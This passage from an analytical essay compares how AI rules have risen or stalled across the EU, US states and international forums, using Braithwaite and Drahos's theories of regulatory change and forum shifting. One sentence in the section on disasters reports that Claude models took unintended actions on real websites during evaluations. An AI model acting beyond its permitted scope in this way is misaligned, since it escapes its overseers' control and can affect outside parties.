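The European committee's delays have helped change the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whose preamble gives the missing standards as one reason for postponement. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved to 2 August 2028.

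By late 2026 the Commission had given legal effect to one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC had approved in June. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard began to carry the presumption of compliance on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the EU's Official Journal. The others were still in development. The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. It instead points companies to a code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption.

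EN 18286 follows the ISO 9000 tradition in requiring companies to keep improving their quality management systems, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). This is weaker than the measurable yearly improvement in outcomes that Braithwaite and Drahos wanted, because a company can improve its procedures every year while its products discriminate as much as before.

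The Omnibus mostly delayed duties under the Act, but it also relaxed some. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said Brussels had only bought itself time. If even a critic who wanted lighter rules sees little change, the EU has not lowered its standard very far.

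An earlier proposal would have done more damage. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, it made the start of the high-risk duties depend on when standards arrived, with December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as recruitment. Companies with experts on the committee would have had an incentive to work slowly. The final law set fixed dates instead. But the EU has now postponed duties once because standards were late, and companies may expect it to do so again.

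### From Seoul to Springfield

American rules for frontier AI have tightened more steadily, although they began as promises. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks defining intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Some missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their frameworks.

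California made publication compulsory for the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, but signed SB 53 a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. In the statute's findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough. Braithwaite and Drahos had found that law more often follows a new business practice than the reverse, and SB 53 is a good example. The law makes only part of the Seoul promise a duty. A company must obey its own framework, but the state doesn't decide which risks are intolerable.

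New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. New York's legislature had passed a bill with the 72-hour deadline in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so the shorter deadline was not a step up from an existing California law. California's influence came later and lowered part of New York's standard. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the text closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

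Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's vetoed bill had also required annual audits. Illinois may have taken the idea from that bill, from the debate in other states or from auditing in finance, and the order of events doesn't establish which. Still, a reform plan can survive a veto and become law elsewhere, which is consistent with Braithwaite and Drahos's advice.

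Businesses were also divided over SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and industry groups lobbied against. Anthropic already published a framework, so the law required little change from it while binding its competitors. This gave Anthropic a weaker motive than DuPont had, because Anthropic had no substitute product to sell.

Auditors may become AI's gatekeepers, but they will have less leverage than the classification societies had. A surveyor can see whether a tanker has separate ballast tanks, whereas an auditor has to judge whether a company's risk assessment is adequate. A tanker without a certificate also couldn't get insurance, and AI developers face no comparable obstacle. Cloud companies could create one by refusing to supply computing power to a developer that failed its audit. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft profit from the releases they would have to stop, because they build models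 themselves and invest in other developers.

Congress could undo much of this by passing a law that preempts, or overrides, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order itself can't repeal those laws. If Congress set a national minimum, Illinois could keep its audits, but a national maximum at California's level would end them and probably New York's 72-hour rule too.

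### The disaster step in 2026

Legislators based these state laws on forecasts, the companies' own warnings and each other's bills. None of the laws began with an AI disaster, so they aren't evidence for the disaster sequence. But they don't refute Braithwaite and Drahos, who describe several ways standards can rise.

The clearest case from 2026 began early in the year, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, caused a scandal by using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. The European Union's Omnibus then added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The preamble mentions the widespread use of such systems without naming Grok, so the scandal was probably one cause among several. Still, the stricter rule followed the public alarm within months,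 in the same law that postponed the duties on recruitment software.

The ban also resembles the German approach to technology. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble lists several, including filters and training a model to refuse, but does not require any particular one. Their adequacy depends on the state of the art and on whether they demonstrably work, so the standard should rise as better safeguards appear.

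The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had a less lasting effect. The export controls ended within three weeks. The voluntary testing framework survived, but a government can abandon it more easily than a statute. Anthropic tightened its own rules in response to another incident, as the chemical industry did after Bhopal. In October it reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, though it can restore that access at any time.

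The difference may be who could see the harm. The faked images had identifiable victims, and few companies wanted to defend the practice in public. A flaw in a model's safeguards is technical, and in the Mythos case the evidence stayed largely private. The disaster sequence depends on mass concern, which is hard to arouse over something the public can't inspect.

### Ritualism

In work published in 2024, Braithwaite describes how the upward sequence can stall through ritualism, a term from the sociologist Robert Merton. Governments endorse a goal that the public shares, adopt the approved procedures, and then game them so that little changes. At successive climate summits, leaders made specific commitments that their countries did not meet. Long-term plans make this easy, because the leader who announces a target has usually left office by the time it falls due.

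Ritualism is a serious challenge to the 1999 article's optimism about weak agreements. In the article, a vague text is the start of something stronger, but a ritualist government can stop there because it already has the credit for acting. The two cases look identical in their first years, so nobody could have told from the Seoul commitments alone which one they were. California's decision to make publication compulsory counts against ritualism. But its law has no equivalent to the companies' stronger promise to stop if they could not control the risks.

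Published frameworks are especially easy to treat as a ritual, because a company can comply with the law by writing a vague one and following it to the letter. Braithwaite's remedies are activists who keep reminding governments of their promises, and inspectors who spend time inside the organizations they regulate instead of checking documents from a desk. Illinois's yearly audits may uncover risks that a company missed or chose not to disclose if auditors test models and question engineers, but they will become another ritual if auditors only confirm that the company has a framework and has signed the right forms.

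## Forum shifting, the AI summits and rival international bodies

Governments that lose an argument in one international organization can take it to another, much as the idea of annual AI audits failed in California and later passed in Illinois. Braithwaite and Drahos call this forum shifting in *Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles* (2000), a chapter of their book. A state can move its agenda to another organization, abandon an organization, or pursue one agenda in several organizations at once so that they compete to please it. A powerful state can also practise forum blocking, keeping an organization from taking up an agenda that threatens the state's interests.

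Braithwaite and Drahos use UNESCO, the United Nations (UN) agency for education, science and culture, as their example of abandonment. The United States left at the end of 1984, complaining of politicization and of plans for a new world information order that it saw as a threat to press freedom. UNESCO lost about a quarter of its budget. Braithwaite and Drahos say such an exit is partly meant to shock an organization into becoming more compliant to win back the state and its money. UNESCO dropped the plans, but the United States did not rejoin until 2003.

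UNESCO is also the only clear example of forum blocking that Braithwaite and Drahos found. One of its officials told them that copyright was not a priority there. This is weak evidence, but a successful block leaves no vote or draft treaty to study.

Braithwaite and Drahos date forum shifting to the period of American dominance after the Second World War. Before the war there were too few international organizations to offer much choice. American lawyers were already used to shopping for a favourable court, and American negotiators applied the habit abroad. Forum shifting favours powerful states because losing a large contributor hurts an organization much more than losing a small one. Weak states do best in bodies where each country has a vote and weak states are the majority, but a powerful state can escape that majority by negotiating somewhere else.

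### How patent rules moved from forum to forum

Intellectual property is the fullest example of forum shifting. In the early 1980s the main forum was the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. According to Drahos's *Expanding Intellectual Property's Empire* (2003), developing countries were using their numbers there to propose rules that suited importers of technology. The drug company Pfizer worried about generic manufacturers in countries such as India. Its executives were among the leading supporters of moving the subject into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the WTO. GATT's procedure for settling disputes could make the rules enforceable.

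The United States couldn't bring intellectual property into trade talks alone. The US trade representative reported that Europe, Japan and Canada gave the idea no real support. Edmund Pratt, Pfizer's chief executive, chaired the business committee that advised the trade representative. In March 1986 he and John Opel of IBM formed a group of thirteen large American companies. Its members urged European and Japanese companies to press their own governments, and by September intellectual property was on the agenda for the next round of trade talks. Those talks produced TRIPS, the 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, which requires WTO members to meet minimum standards, including patents on medicines.

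During the TRIPS talks there were suggestions that the United States would ease off in bilateral negotiations if developing countries accepted the agreement, but it stepped them up instead. In June 2001 African states raised access to medicines in the TRIPS Council, the WTO body that oversees the agreement. By the end of the year WTO members had agreed a declaration on public health that the American drug industry saw as a setback. The United States then used bilateral trade deals to seek what it could not get in the Council. For example, TRIPS protects drug companies' test data against "unfair commercial use", but the 2003 deal with Singapore bars regulators for five years from relying on the data to approve a competitor's product. The deal also limits when Singapore can license a patented product without the owner's consent. Drahos notes that countries accepting such limits may end up with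 stronger patent rights than the United States has, because other American laws allow compulsory licences.

TRIPS, the North American trade agreement and the bilateral treaties all set minimum standards of intellectual property protection and let countries exceed them. A country that resisted higher standards in one forum could therefore face the same demand in the next, and whatever it conceded became the new minimum. American industry also had enough staff to follow the negotiations. A committee with forty industry members reviewed drafts for all the American negotiations on intellectual property, while a small country might have a few officials to cover every forum.

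### Four summits

Almost any new AI body could look like forum shifting, because some government is always dissatisfied with the existing ones. Under a stricter test, an actor shifts forums only if it faced defeat or constraint in an existing forum and moved its agenda for that reason, so creating a forum where none existed does not count. This test is narrower than Braithwaite and Drahos's definition, which also covers a state that pursues an agenda in two organizations without losing in either, but it distinguishes a strategy from an increase in the number of meetings.

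The AI summits did not begin as forum shifting, because Britain, which held the first one, had not lost a dispute about the most capable AI models in another forum. That summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was about the safety of those models. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the EU. Other bodies were already discussing AI, but Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. They drew on a workshop with summit organizers, who had reason to think their series unique.

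South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies made their safety commitments and the agenda grew to include innovation and inclusiveness. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. In Paris in February 2025, France and its co-chair India added subjects such as culture and the future of work. About sixty countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

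Both signed a year later at the New Delhi summit, the first of the series held in the Global South. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists them among the endorsers with China, Russia and France. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the later total at 91 countries and organizations and notes the text's emphasis on national sovereignty. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes its principles as voluntary. Safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley, but in New Delhi it was part of one of seven "pillars", and others covered economic growth, science and wider access to AI.

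The United States refused to sign in Paris and then signed in New Delhi, which resembles the UNESCO case, in which a powerful state withholds support until it gets terms it can accept. But the United States never left the summits, and India had its own reasons to emphasize development and sovereignty. The drafts might show whether American negotiators asked for the changes. The agenda also widened within a single series of summits as each host chose its themes, so nobody moved it between forums. Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, wants to stress participation by developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

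On 23 September 2026 France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France justified the meeting by arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The move looks a little like forum shifting, because the AI summits had lost their focus on safety. However, France itself had done much to widen the summits' agenda, so it can hardly have been escaping a defeat there.

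### The United States and the UN

The United States suffered a defeat at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in February 2026 it approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July, with participants from more than 170 countries. Zhang (2026) reports in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there for a global governance mechanism.

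Shortly before the Dialogue, the US government offered an alternative. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with technology supply chains. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In November, ten countries, including India, signed a further declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

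Pax Silica does not pass the test for forum shifting, because it began in December 2025, before the vote on the panel, and the United States had not lost a fight over supply chains at the UN. The Declaration on AI Opportunity is a better candidate. It takes the question the UN was discussing, how governments should approach AI, to a smaller group of friendlier countries. But no public evidence shows that the vote caused the move. The Trump administration already opposed global governance of AI and would probably have wanted such a declaration anyway.

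American policy at the UN looks more like attempted forum blocking. At the Security Council meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The UN has kept discussing AI. In the General Assembly's general debate that month, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But the United States may only want to block binding rules. The Dialogue and the panel can't make any, and the United States can veto any resolution in the Security Council.

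The United States, which rejoined UNESCO in 2023, will also leave that body again at the end of December 2026. This is abandonment in the book's sense, but there is no sign that AI was the reason, although UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. When the State Department announced the exit in July 2025, it objected to what it called divisive social and cultural causes and to the admission of Palestine, not to AI rules.

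### China's new organization

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is easier to mistake for forum shifting. China proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed a treaty to establish it in Shanghai (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia.

WAICO would count as forum shifting only if China had been losing in another forum, and it was not obviously losing at the UN. Ten days before the WAICO signing, China's envoy told the Global Dialogue that the UN should remain the "main channel", according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative on AI governance, Xinhua reported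 in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China had also signed the New Delhi declaration five months before the WAICO signing. It had no seat in the G7, but it had never belonged to that group and so could not have moved its agenda out of it.

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) prefer another theory, "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones. Writing before the treaty, they compared WAICO with fourteen other AI bodies and agreements. They scored each by its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness minus its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's Dialogue and panel 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. They found no established global body that both admitted any state without testing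 its values and centred its agenda on development.

Their explanation fits better than forum shifting because it does not require China to have lost elsewhere first. The scores are less convincing, because an organization that took both development and safety seriously would land in the middle of the scale, beside one that cared about neither. WAICO's founding agreement promises AI that is safe as well as beneficial and fair, but WAICO is too new to have a record by which to judge that promise.

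China's use of WAICO resembles the strategy of pursuing one agenda in several organizations, because China promotes help for countries with little AI capacity both there and at the UN. If the UN moved too slowly or attached conditions China disliked, China could put more of its effort into WAICO. That would be forum shifting, but it hasn't happened yet.

### The EU in the Council of Europe

The EU influenced a treaty that another organization, the Council of Europe, was already writing. The Council of Europe is a human rights body whose 46 member states include all 27 EU countries. It began work on AI in 2019, and its committee drafted general principles for all uses of AI that affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The EU's AI Act instead mostly treats AI as a product whose maker must control its risks, partly because the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights. A stricter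 treaty would have made the Act less attractive as a model for other countries.

In November 2022 EU governments authorized the European Commission to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty on the EU's behalf. In draft instructions, they told it to seek a text that was fully compatible with the AI Act, based on levels of risk, and gave an important role to technical standards and certification. The EU was promoting its own approach in a second organization, but it had not been defeated in its own legislature, so this does not meet the test for forum shifting either. The closest term is forum blocking, because the EU was trying to stop the Council of Europe from producing a rival to its law, though the term fits imperfectly because the EU wanted the treaty to exist.

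The EU didn't control the content of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty lets each party decide how to address risks from private companies, as American negotiators wanted. The United States took part as an observer and signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration's hostility to global governance makes ratification unlikely. Like TRIPS, the treaty lets parties give wider protection than it requires, so it could set a minimum standard for later agreements. The summit declarations are not binding, and the next host is free to start again.

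### Who else can change the forum

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer has shown that weaker states shift forums too. Developing countries that disliked TRIPS took their case to organizations concerned with biodiversity, public health and human rights. *From Forum Shopping to Forum Shaping* (Kranke 2017) gives further examples of states that were not superpowers, such as Norway and Japan, which sought more generous whaling limits through the convention on trade in endangered species instead of the whaling convention. Drahos would reply that weak states can change the forum but can't follow up with an offer of market access or a threat of sanctions. This holds for patents, where developing countries won the 2001 declaration and then faced the same demands in bilateral talks. It matters less for AI as long as most of what the forums produce is voluntary.

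Drahos differs more sharply from Hannah Murphy and Aynsley Kellow over whether having many forums is good. Murphy and Kellow (2016), in *Forum Shopping and Global Governance*, argue that competition between forums is often healthy, because a smaller group can make progress when consensus rules hold up a large one. Drahos observed that developing countries and campaigners did best when they could concentrate on one highly visible forum, the TRIPS Council. The evidence on AI leans towards Drahos's view. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant initiatives. A government that cannot staff every forum gains little from having more of them. Even so, a small group can sometimes reach agreement when a large one can't, as the narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States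 and China in 2026 may show.

Kranke objects that both sides pay too much attention to states. International organizations also decide what choices are available, for example by transferring a subject from one body to another, which Kranke calls "forum shaping". By attending the signing in Shanghai, Guterres made it easier for governments to join WAICO without seeming to turn against the UN. But he could not create or fund the organization, and Natorski concludes that states still make the decisive choices about AI.

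The book's focus on the United States is a bigger problem. Even in the patent case, the United States made no progress until European and Japanese companies had won over their governments. Braithwaite and Drahos knew this, and they found that global rules usually followed when the United States and the European Commission agreed. The two disagree about whether binding AI rules are desirable at all, so the United States is unlikely to be able to repeat what it did with TRIPS. It can keep the UN from binding it and win friendly countries' support for its own declarations, but those declarations won't bind the EU or China.

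Braithwaite and Drahos also describe organizations competing for the favour of one powerful state, whereas by late 2026 two such states were competing for members. India hosted an AI summit and signed the American supply chain declaration, while Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration and then helped to found WAICO. Countries like these may be able to bargain for computing power, training or investment before they join anything. Developing countries did not have this advantage when the United States moved patent negotiations into trade talks.
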